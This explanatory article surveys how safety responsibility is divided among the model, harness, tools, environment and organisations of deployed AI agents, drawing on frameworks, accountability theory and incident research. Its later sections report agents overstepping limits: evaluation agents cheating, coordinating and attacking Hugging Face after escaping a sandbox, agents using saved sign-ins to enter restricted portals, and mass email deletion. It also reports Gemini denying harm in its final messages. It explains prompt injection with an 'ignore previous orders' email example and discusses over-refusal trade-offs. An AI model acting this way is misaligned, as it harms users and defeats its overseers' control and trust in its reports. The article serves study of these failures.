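# Assigning responsibility for safety across the components, tooling and operations of deployed AI systems

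## The parts of a deployed AI system and the meanings of responsibility

A deployed AI system is a model together with the software, tools, data, permissions, people and procedures through which it acts. The model is a trained network that turns input into text or proposed actions. It cannot pay an invoice or delete a file by itself. Other software must carry out the action, and someone must have given that software the access it needs. Different teams, often in different companies, usually build and run these parts, so when a system harms someone, it can be unclear which part failed and who should have prevented it. Assigning responsibility for safety means settling these questions for each part, preferably before any harm occurs.

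Much current writing on the subject concerns agents, which are systems in which a model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and acts on the results. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post from the developer of the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes what happened and adjusts until it finishes the task or needs a person. NIST, the US standards institute, gives a more mechanical definition in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), where an agent consists of at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools.

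### One expense receipt, followed through the system

Anthropic divides an agent into four components (model, harness, tools and environment) and illustrates them with the example of an employee who asks an assistant to submit the receipts from a business trip.

The employee uploads a photo of a hotel bill. It goes first to the harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions and context, runs its tool calls and applies limits. Anthropic's sample instructions are to flag anything over a hundred dollars, or never to submit an expense without the user's confirmation. The harness passes the photo and the instructions to the model, which transcribes the bill, picks out the vendor and the amount, chooses a category and proposes a submission. The proposal is still only text that names a tool and the values to put into it. Once the employee confirms, the harness sends the request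 to the company's expense software. That software is a tool, meaning a service or program the model can call. Anthropic notes that without tools, the model could read the receipt but not file it. Other tools might query a database, make a payment or send an email.

Then the expense software rejects the claim because the room cost more than the nightly cap. The rejection goes back to the model as new input, but it doesn't state the amount of the cap or any other rule that might apply, so the assistant pauses and asks the employee whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. Whether it can do so depends on the environment, which is where the agent runs and the files, networks, accounts and credentials it can reach there. The same agent can reach different data on a corporate laptop inside the company network than on a personal phone, so the stakes differ too.

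Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) divides the same system into eight components in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Several of them, such as instructions and guardrails, fall inside Anthropic's harness. Memory, the protocols agents use to communicate with tools and each other, and the logging used to reconstruct what an agent did are easy to miss in a four-part scheme. IMDA also distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, two things people tend to conflate. Action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is how far it can decide for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An assistant that can write to the expense system but needs a person's approval each time has a wider action-space and less autonomy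 than one that can search policy documents freely but change nothing.

Anthropic's four layers leave out people and procedures, although the same post discusses user approvals in some detail. Finance staff set the nightly cap and write the policy, an administrator gave the assistant access to the shared drive, a manager signs off the claim, and support staff take the call when the payment is wrong. Suppose finance raised the cap in the spring but left the old policy document on the drive. The model reads the document correctly, the harness applies its limits, the tool responds and the environment grants the right access, but the employee still gets wrong advice. The fault is at a connection, which is a point where data or commands pass between two parts, teams or organisations. Integration is the work of joining parts into one system, including the assumptions built into each part about the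 others. Operations is the work of running the system after launch, including releases, configuration, monitoring, support and incident response. Keeping the policy document current is part of operations and would not appear in a diagram of the software.

### The organisations behind the parts

Seven kinds of organisation or person commonly stand behind a system like this one.

| Role | What it contributes | In the receipt example |
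|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trains a model and offers it to others | The maker of the model that transcribes the bill |
| Cloud platform | Rents out the computers, storage and account controls on which the rest runs | The host of the assistant and its logs |
| Agent framework maker | Publishes reusable code for building a harness | The source of the code that passes tool calls back and forth |
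| Tool supplier | Runs a service the model can call | The vendor of the expense software |
| Application developer | Joins model, harness and tools into a product | The company that sells the assistant |
| Deployer | Puts the system to use under its own authority | The employer |
| User | Makes the requests and often approves the actions | The employee back from the trip |

One company can fill several of these roles. Anthropic trains Claude, sells applications built on it, and created the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools and data, which it has since donated to a Linux Foundation body. An employer that builds its own assistant is both application developer and deployer. The vocabulary is also not settled. "Developer" on its own may mean the firm that trained the model or the firm that built the product. NIST avoids this ambiguity by referring to upstream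 developers of models and downstream providers of agent systems. IMDA revised its account of the supply chain in May 2026 to separate platform providers from system providers or app developers.

### Safety, security and reliability

If the assistant misreads one receipt in fifty, it has a reliability problem: a part does not do its job consistently.

A security problem usually involves someone with a hostile purpose. Anthropic gives the example of an agent searching an inbox where one email contains an instruction to ignore previous orders and forward the last ten messages to an outside address. A vulnerable model might comply. This is called prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly follows an instruction contained in material it reads.

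A safety failure can also happen without an attacker or a fault in any component. Suppose the employee claims for a prescription bought on the trip. The assistant files the receipt correctly, but the expense software is set to copy every receipt to the whole team, so colleagues learn of the employee's medical condition.

The formal definitions support this. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) collects them as part of a dispute over model-level safety work. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard, a system is safe when it carries no more risk than society will tolerate, and risk depends on how likely and how severe the harm would be. The engineer Nancy Leveson adds that safety is an emergent property of a whole system, so nobody can tell whether a system is safe by examining one component alone. Computer scientists commonly define security formally as the enforcement of a policy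 that divides a system's possible states into authorised and unauthorised ones, and a breach is any entry into an unauthorised state. The prescription receipt involved no breach by that definition, because the settings authorised every step.

Safety and security overlap. Singhal notes that engineers often distinguish them by intent, treating accidents as safety problems and adversaries as security problems, but grants that the contrasts are not fixed borders between disciplines. NIST's security risks include the case of an uncompromised model that pursues misaligned objectives, meaning goals its developers or users did not intend, which need not involve an outside attacker.

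### Duty, blame and the accountable owner

"Responsible" can have a forward-looking or a backward-looking meaning. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) surveys how several disciplines use the word and related terms. Forward-looking responsibility is an obligation to perform a task. For example, finance has to keep the policy document current, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Backward-looking responsibility is a causal link between someone's conduct and a failure that has already happened.

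Blame requires a causal link, but it also depends on what the person was able to do, what they knew and what they intended. A finance clerk who left the old document on the drive helped to cause the wrong advice, but if nobody had told the clerk that an assistant would read the drive, most people would blame the clerk very little. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws on the philosopher Joel Feinberg for a shorter version, in which blame requires both causation and a faulty action.

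Cooper and colleagues, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, treat an actor as accountable when it has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify itself to a forum, which can question it, judge it and possibly impose sanctions. The forum can be a regulator, a board or the injured person's lawyer. Anyone setting up an accountability relationship has to specify who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The outcome can be a remedy instead of a punishment. Cranefield and Oren's list of remedies includes correcting the error, compensating the person harmed and changing procedures so that the failure does not recur.

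Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of the term. Practical work therefore needs fixed meanings for "responsible" and "accountable", and business management already has them in the responsibility charts that many firms use. The responsible party is whoever does the work, and several people may share it. The accountable owner is the one person or party that decides about a part or connection and answers for its safety. For example, three administrators might maintain the link between the assistant and the shared drive. If only the head of finance systems can approve or cut that link, and has to answer for it, that person is its accountable owner.

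An accountable owner need not have caused the harm. Cooper and colleagues observe that an organisation or a law may designate someone because of their place in a hierarchy, their ability to give explanations or their ability to pay. Legal liability, meaning who must face consequences under the law, is separate from this accountability, and a contract or a court may assign it to someone else.

### The problem of many hands

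In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers. Three were the habit of treating software bugs as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and software firms' ability to own their products while disclaiming liability for them. The other was the problem of many hands, which writers on AI have long discussed. When many people contribute to an outcome, the visible and immediate cause of a mishap is often far removed from the decision that mattered.

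Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate the four levels at which she saw this happen. Companies produce software in settings where no one person is responsible for every development decision. Within a company, separate groups write separate modules, which often depend on outside code. Finished systems rely on other systems, which may be unreliable or may fit together badly. Hardware adds more uncertainty, because a harm can come from the code, the physical machine or the interface between them. All four levels can operate at once.

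Nissenbaum's case was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, documented six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. According to Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, a technician who quickly typed a certain incorrect series of commands could trigger a software error. The machine released radiation while the display indicated that it had not, so the technician gave the dose again. The technician acted last, but many other people had contributed to the accidents. Programmers had written the faulty code, and the manufacturer had replaced the mechanical interlocks of its earlier machines with software. The Online Ethics Center's *Therac-25 Socio-technical Analysis* adds that, at the hospitals,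 an unplugged camera in the treatment room left the operator unable to see a patient in trouble, and that accidents went unreported and so did nothing to prevent later ones.

Machine learning adds more groups to the list. One group frames the problem and assembles the data, another picks and trains a model, and a third monitors it in use. Cooper and colleagues also point out that many products now incorporate a pre-trained model, itself built by many people, who designed it for general use without knowing how a particular customer would use it. The provider may be partly at fault if it never stated the limits of proper use, but more of the fault shifts to the customer if the provider stated those limits and the customer ignored them. Cooper and colleagues call tracing such harms an addressable technical challenge.

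### The moral crumple zone

When many people contribute to a harm, there may be nobody to answer for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame may then fall on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over what the automated system did. She calls that position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation instead of the person operating it.

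Air France Flight 447 is one of her two main cases. In 2009 ice crystals blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's airspeed. The autopilot could not work without those readings, so control passed to the pilots in a mode without the usual protection against an aerodynamic stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. The controls were not designed to let either pilot feel what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed while the other pulled. The nose then rose so steeply that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

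The French investigators named a combination of causes, including system feedback, training and the crew's responses. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. A CNN report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had already recognised the icing problem in this model and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish also traces the focus on the pilots to the certification rules, which count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The accident arose in the handover between automation and crew, which no certificate covered, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially have failed.

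Elish argues that the pilots received too large a share of the blame, not that they flew well. They had enough altitude to recover and should have known how. Her evidence is a handful of famous accidents and mostly American press coverage, which shows that this pattern occurs but not how common it is. One of her own cases, the Therac-25, is a counterexample. Those accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already placed the fault with the manufacturer and not the technicians.

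The expense assistant puts the employee in a smaller version of the same position. Its harness prompts the employee to confirm each submission, and Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to such repeated prompts. If the employee approves a wrong claim at the thirtieth prompt, the record shows their approval, but other people chose the cap, worded the prompt and gave the assistant access to an out-of-date policy.

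## Why safety work concentrated on the model

Most research and regulation on AI safety has started with the model rather than the system around it. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) contrast this with traditional, or "downstream", safety engineering, in which engineers assess a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that context includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, is "upstream" because it typically deals with matters that don't depend on one application, such as whether a model can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb.

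The upstream emphasis has several causes, and some of them are good reasons.

### Reach, testing and capability

One model serves many products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, nearly all of which rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. If a provider trains its model to ignore commands hidden in web pages, every product that moves to the new version benefits, and its developers may not need to change anything. Mistakes spread the same way. Singhal points out that one skewed guideline for ranking a model's outputs during training can affect every deployment at once, unless something downstream catches the error.

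A model is also easier to test than the systems that use it. A laboratory can ask two models the same questions before release and compare their scores. An agent's test results also depend on which tools it has and how much it may do without asking for approval, and the model provider often knows neither.

Developers also have an incentive to test this way. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, observe that a company that finds its model giving out dangerous information can train that behaviour away and avoid bad press. If the company instead built the best hacking operation it could around the model, and the operation worked, it may have no way to prevent others from doing the same, and it would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model that people can use for attacks. They think the company would prefer not to find out. They also suspect that people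 kept treating safety as a property of models because the belief suited everyone. Companies could decide with confidence whether to release a model, researchers could apply the technical methods they already had, and liability would be simple, since a company would pay only if its model's safety guarantees failed.

The best reason for starting with the model is that many of the gravest harms people fear from AI depend on what the model can do. If a model knows too little biology to help anyone make a pathogen, a careless deployer is unlikely to turn it into a product that can. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sorts models into three tiers of biological and chemical risk. The lowest tier covers models that are little more useful than a search engine, the middle tier covers those that give meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known threat, and the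 top tier covers those that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A model also reaches the top tier if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention once it is connected to laboratory equipment, so part of the danger on this scale comes from the tools a model uses.

### Frameworks and laws written around models

A frontier safety framework sets capability thresholds for a developer's models and commits the developer to safeguards once a model crosses one. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. Reaching a "Critical" threshold requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

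OpenAI wrote the newer *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers severe risks from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's definition of these risks includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Before deployment, each covered model is evaluated to estimate whether it has reached a new risk tier. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI adds safeguards or does not deploy the model.

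California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, made these voluntary frameworks mandatory. According to Singhal, large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework and report critical safety incidents, and the state can penalise those that don't report. These incidents include a model using deception, outside testing, to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The law creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. The EU AI Act also ties systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and requires their providers to evaluate the models, test them adversarially and report serious incidents.

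The expense assistant that copied an employee's prescription receipt to the whole team would fall far below all of these thresholds, because it caused no deaths and a less capable model would have done the same thing.

### The argument that a model cannot see the context

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the assumption behind much of this work, that a model's safety can be assessed without reference to its use. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can pose a safety question about a model without first specifying where and how it will be used.

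Their main example is phishing. Suppose someone asks a model to write an email telling a named employee that a project deadline is urgent and that the details are in the attachment. A manager might send exactly that message. The phishing version is malicious because of the attachment or the linked web page, which the attacker has no reason to show to the model. The model therefore receives the same request in both cases and has to treat them alike. Agreeing would help the attacker, but refusing would also block ordinary office correspondence and marketing. Better training doesn't remove this dilemma, because the request doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart. Phishing differs from a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules, because the phisher doesn't need the model to break any rule. Jailbreaks are potentially something developers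 can fix.

Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in disinformation. Even if a model refused every request for a false statement, a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false content did. For biological weapons, they argue that most of a terrorist's questions would concern synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all help with bioengineering to be sure of not assisting the terrorist.

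They conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses stop phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. The company that hosts a model can also review an account's past activity. Intent is easier to judge this way than from a single request, because an analyst may have hundreds of queries to examine and sometimes an actual attack as evidence.

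The argument is mainly about misuse, including harmless-looking misuse such as a student getting a model to do homework. Narayanan and Kapoor exempt content that is wrong however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and say that training models to refuse such requests is important. Memorised copyrighted material is another exception. They think the argument also applies, less strongly, to many accidents, biased outputs and prompt injections, but don't work those cases out. They agree that studying the model makes sense when people rely on a flawed one for legal or medical advice.

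The strength of the argument against model-level work depends on how much refusals hinder legitimate users. In a footnote on sexual images made without the subject's consent, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that refusing all sexual images of people is a worthwhile trade, because a model cannot determine whether the person pictured agreed. Refusing to write any emails would clearly not be worthwhile. Biology is a harder case. In 2024 they wrote that the information was already on the internet and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, culturing cells and spreading the agent. The middle tier in OpenAI's 2026 framework describes a model that can troubleshoot such work for a novice. If models can do that, refusing a band of advanced biology questions may be justified, even though it would also block legitimate researchers, whom the model cannot distinguish from other users.

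An agent that can open a link has more context than a chatbot that only receives a request. This helps only a little, because the attacker still chooses what the agent sees and can put the malicious page online after the agent has written the email.

### The reply that safety is sometimes a model property

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes on AI and law, replied in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe agrees with many of the original essay's points but objects to its blanket claim. He argues that people can sometimes improve safety by intervening directly on the model, but that at other times they should intervene on the system or the context of deployment. Choosing the best place to intervene, he says, takes skill and case-by-case judgment.

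This is a claim about where to intervene, while Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about what information a model can have, so the two conflict less than their titles suggest. Both lead to the same conclusion on sexual images of children. On phishing, the original argument still holds, since a model-level refusal would do little good and have serious drawbacks. The reply is strongest for a harm that the essay mostly leaves aside, a model that deceives its developer or resists shutdown. The danger then comes from the model's own behaviour and not from a fact that an attacker has hidden, so changing that behaviour is reasonable, although limiting the model's access would help too. Neither argument helps much with the out-of-date expense policy in the shared drive. No one misused the assistant, and no plausible change to the model would have given it the information that finance had raised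 the cap.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) disputes the assumption that a system is safe if its parts don't fail. In engineering, a component fails when it doesn't meet its requirements, and it is reliable if it probably won't fail over a given time under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. Leveson argues that neither reliability nor safety implies the other.

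Leveson uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander to illustrate what she calls a component interaction accident, as opposed to a component failure accident. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced spurious signals, as expected. Others on the project had told the software engineers that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut off the descent engines, as its requirements specified, and the craft crashed. The legs and the software both worked, but the system's designers had not accounted for how they would interact, so making either more reliable would not have saved the spacecraft. Leveson argues that such accidents become more common as designs grow more complex.

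Unreliable behaviour can also be safe. Operators have sometimes prevented accidents by ignoring a prescribed procedure that was wrong for the situation. Conversely, a whole plant may produce chemicals very reliably while leaking toxic material into the neighbourhood.

Safety is an emergent property in this sense. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) explains that an emergent property is simple to describe for the whole system but hard or impossible to describe in terms of its parts. The lander's engines had to keep running until the craft was down. That condition is easy to state for the spacecraft, but no description of the legs alone or the software alone contains it.

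Kroll and colleagues apply the idea to AI. A model's benchmark scores for fairness, safety or alignment and its robustness to altered inputs are properties of a component. They consider these properties necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety. One of their examples is a model that American health organisations used to allocate care to high-risk patients. Its developers used past healthcare costs to measure how ill each patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs, although the developers had been explicitly concerned about bias. Testing how accurately the model predicted costs would not have exposed the problem.

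Evidence about a component may also fail to carry over to a new setting. When Boeing added a subsystem to its 737 MAX-8, it argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of safety. The MAX-8 version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. A deployer makes a similar inference when it relies on a model's published test results but gives the model different tools and users.

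### Do frontier frameworks secure only a component?

Singhal used the systems view to criticize frontier frameworks in November 2026, arguing that what developers call safety is closer to security. Under the frameworks, the developer, not society, decides which risks are tolerable. It chooses the risk categories, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough, much as the owner of a computer network writes its security policy. The frameworks also concentrate on keeping one component, the model, within set limits. The model could stay within every limit while the people and software around it cause harm, so a developer can fully satisfy its framework and still deploy an unsafe system.

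Singhal calls the error the conscience fallacy, the belief that a system is safe because someone has installed a conscience in its most visible component. The fallacy also affects who gets blamed. When people say that a model "went rogue", they blame the machine and leave out the people who trained, configured and deployed it. Singhal describes this as the mirror image of Elish's moral crumple zone, in which the human operator takes the blame for the machine.

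This description is partly unfair to the frameworks. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to monitoring after release, human investigation of suspicious use, an incident response plan, and security controls on its staff and networks. It also states that the risks of harmful manipulation may be best handled through system-level measures such as monitoring, rather than through tests of the model before release. Some of these safeguards outside the model have delayed development. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

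Legal duties also extend beyond the model. Under the EU AI Act, organisations that deploy high-risk systems must use them as instructed and assign oversight to competent people with the authority to exercise it. In *Beyond Safe Models*, Terren (2025) considers these duties too limited because they concentrate on procedures such as record-keeping and don't assess whether the deployer has the capacity or the incentives to use the system responsibly. A multinational with its own lawyers and auditors can fall in the same risk class as a small recruitment platform using an off-the-shelf tool.

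Singhal anticipates the objection and accepts that practice is moving beyond the model, but argues that the question of who decides remains. OpenAI's arrangements support this narrower point. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Outside experts advise, but nobody outside the company decides how much risk is acceptable.

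Model providers also control only part of a deployed system. OpenAI can investigate an account that runs an influence campaign, but it doesn't choose the sharing settings in an employer's expense software. Its framework wouldn't be a sensible place to regulate those settings either, because it covers much more severe harms. So Singhal is right that compliance with a frontier framework doesn't show that a deployed system is safe. Singhal expressly leaves open the separate question of whether the frameworks reduce harm.

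Singhal goes too far in doubting that better boundaries could close the gap. That doubt relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend tightly on one another, and that added safeguards bring new complexity. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) replied in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow had considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. Designers can also remove a hazard or loosen the links between parts. Air traffic control loosens them by dividing the sky into sectors, limiting how controllers hand aircraft from one sector to the next, and keeping planes far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake in time.

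### What developers publish about whole agents

If safety depends on the whole system, a buyer would want test results for the agent as well as the model inside it. Staufer and colleagues looked for such results when they recorded 45 kinds of information about each of the 30 agents they studied. They used public documents and corrections from the companies, and their data are current as of 31 December 2025.

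| What the developer has made public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A reference to an AI safety framework | 15 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Some internal safety results | 5 |
| A system card specific to the agent | 4 |
| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a system and what it found. The four agents with their own cards are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (The main findings list all four, but a case study in the same paper counts only two.) Their three developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also train the models inside these agents. The companies that build agents on someone else's model published no comparable card.

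These figures measure disclosure, not testing. A company may test thoroughly but keep the results private or show them only to customers. Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 drew substantive comments. The study also excluded agents built for a single field, such as legal analysis, where the figures may differ.

Gaps were most common among enterprise agents, which businesses configure to automate their own work. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 66% of the safety entries on these products, compared with 44% for chat agents. Enterprise vendors tend to treat safety as compliance certification and data security. HubSpot's Breeze is typical. It runs on OpenAI's models, holds several certifications and has undergone penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break in, but HubSpot hasn't published the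 method or the results. The customer sets the agent's permissions and decides which actions need approval. Neither party has a full view of the system, because HubSpot can't foresee every use of the agent and customers can't inspect the model.

Even the four cards do not cover the deployed system. An employer that connects one of these agents to its own files, payment software and staff procedures creates a combination that the agent's developer never tested, so the employer would have to test it.

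## Where failures in deployed AI systems occur

If safety belongs to the whole system, records of real failures should show many causes outside the model. Several groups of researchers have collected such records, and one group has rebuilt incidents to test what caused them. Their results only partly support the claim. In the rebuilt incidents, harm usually required both a hazard (a state of the system that can lead to harm under foreseeable conditions) and a model that failed to avoid it.

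### The ROGUE-AI catalogue

The most detailed evidence comes from *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, November 2026). Their system, ROGUE-AI, uses AI agents to find public reports of agent incidents, check the reports against better sources and rebuild the incidents offline. The paper counts events first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 in which an agent acted through a tool and the action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal.

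The searches found 253 incidents. ROGUE-AI compared each with the most detailed source available, such as a company's own account or a security advisory. It confirmed 168 records without changes and another 76 after correcting a number, a date or a model's name. Seven stayed unconfirmed and two conflicted with their sources. For one of those two, the headline was that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and concluded that human error was the cause.

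Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 were eligible for replication. Wang and colleagues excluded cases where the vendor's infrastructure failed, the agent did what a malicious owner wanted, or nobody could reproduce the event without training a model. Coding agents account for 67 of the 199, more than any other kind of agent. AI labelers then assigned each incident a single root cause. The table shows the five causes for which Wang and colleagues report both totals.

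| Root cause | What the agent did | Eligible incidents (199) | Harm in the wild (72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | Followed text in a web page, email or other outside material | 82 | 2 |
| Unchecked authority | Took a high-impact action without the confirmation or limit a human process would require | 27 | 21 |
| Goal overreach | Left its assigned scope in pursuit of its goal | 27 | 10 |
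| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, path, recipient or amount | 25 | 23 |
| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule from its user or owner | 8 | 7 |

Another 21 incidents involved an untrusted component, meaning a tool or software package that was malicious or that changed after someone approved it.

The two columns of numbers differ so much because they draw on different kinds of evidence. In 89 of the 199 incidents, researchers demonstrated an attack on a product already on sale. All but one of these involved an adversary, and 76 were prompt injections. Another 28 incidents happened in vendors' own evaluations, and 10 were attack campaigns described in threat reports. The remaining 72 caused harm in the wild, meaning to real people or organisations in ordinary use, and 62 of those had no attacker. Prompt injection caused two of the 72, so someone who relied only on security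 demonstrations would overestimate how often it causes harm in ordinary use.

Data loss was the most common harm in real-world use, with 32 cases. Some systems caused harm although nobody had tampered with them. One assistant was told only to suggest which emails to delete, but it lost that instruction when it compacted its context (condensed the earlier conversation to save space). It then deleted more than 200 emails. In another case, coding agents used employees' accounts to publish companies' internal screenshots in public code repositories.

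The model may still be at fault when there is no attacker, though. All 199 incidents involve an action that an agent chose, because Wang and colleagues included only incidents that did. When a report gave several causes, the labelers also picked the one closest to the agent's decision, so an agent that deleted the wrong database because of a badly worded request would still count under "wrong target". The catalogue therefore can't show how often systems fail without a bad decision by a model. It also leaves out infrastructure faults, so it probably understates how many failures begin outside the model.

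The labels are also less certain than the counts suggest. When another AI model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, it agreed with them for 66 incidents on whether there was an attacker, and for 55 on the root cause. Changing a few labels would not overturn a majority of 62 out of 72, but it could easily change the order of wrong target (23 incidents) and unchecked authority (21).

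Eligible incidents rose from 63 in 2025 to 136 between January and October 2026, and those without an attacker rose from 13 to 77. More people were using agents and more journalists were writing about them, so the increase doesn't show that agents became more dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI products appear most often, in 53 and 50 incidents. Wang and colleagues think this probably reflects how many users each company has and how open it is. Both counts include incidents from the companies' own evaluations.

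### Rebuilding incidents with and without the hazard

A report can name a cause and be wrong about it. Wang and colleagues therefore treat each report as a causal claim: an agent with a certain task, in an environment containing a certain hazard, takes an action that causes the harm. They build two copies of the environment. The incident condition contains the hazard, and the matched control keeps everything else, including whatever made the action attractive. For a model $M$, the effect of the hazard $H$ on the harm $h$ is

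$$\tau_M = \Pr[h \mid \mathrm{do}(H)] - \Pr[h \mid \mathrm{do}(\neg H)].$$

The "do" means the experimenters add or remove the hazard themselves, instead of observing systems that happen to have it. If the model causes harm in 40% of sessions with the hazard and 1% of those without it, the estimated effect is 39 percentage points.

Their version of the Hugging Face incident shows how small the difference between the two copies can be. In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations with tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them away from other systems. Some agents had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. One of them opened a message board, which about 1,200 agents used. With no outside attacker directing them, 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

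Wang and colleagues rebuilt only the first step, in which agents begin to coordinate. They gave tasks to 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and withheld the decryption key that half of them needed. A line in the configuration file listed a shared message board, and no rule forbade its use. Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted requests for help, the first after 62 seconds. In the control, the same line listed a read-only copy of some files instead, and none of the 70 agents posted on the board, although it was still running. The later step, in which agents escaped the sandbox, depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's infrastructure that an offline test could not reproduce.

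The group built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five models on them: Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.6-sol. Each model normally had three sessions in each condition. A program inspected the files, payments or messages left at the end to determine whether harm had occurred. It did not use the agent's own account because that could be misleading. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions, Gemini's final message omitted or denied the harm.

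The five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions and in at most 1% of control sessions. One replication concerned an OpenAI agent that had entered Australian government health portals, including one for Medicare statistics. In this replication, the five models used a saved browser sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 incident sessions and in none of the 30 control sessions.

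The near-zero rate in the controls is partly due to the design. Before any of the five models ran, a script written to behave recklessly had to cause harm in the incident condition and none in the control. A control that passes this check gives a model little opportunity to do that harm, so a low rate mostly confirms that the builders removed the right thing. The rate in the incident condition is more informative, because the design did not guarantee that models doing ordinary tasks would run into the hazard. That rate also means at least two thirds of the incident sessions ended without harm.

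Wang and colleagues also report reproducing the harm in 89% of the 108 replications, but that figure includes results from models other than the five main ones. The five main models caused harm in 57 replications, or 53%. The group tried older and weaker models on the other 51, and these reproduced the harm in 23 without any change to the replication. Another 16 reproduced it after adjustments, such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a product detail that the original report had left out. The remaining 12 never reproduced it, mostly because the reports gave too little detail about what had led the agent to the harmful step.

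### What the variance result means

Wang and colleagues conclude that whether an incident repeats depends mostly on its environment and task. They attribute 75% of the variance in harm rates to differences between replications, 18% to differences between root causes, and 2% to differences between models.

The results can be laid out in a grid with 108 rows, one for each replication, and five columns, one for each model. Each cell holds the share of that model's sessions that ended in harm, and the variance measures how widely the cells spread around their average. The column averages range only from 18% to 33%, but the rows differ much more. No model caused harm in 51 replications, all five did in 18, and the models split in the other 39. Knowing the replication would therefore help predict a cell's value far better than knowing the model. Knowing only the root cause would help less than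 knowing the replication, because two incidents with the same cause often turned out differently.

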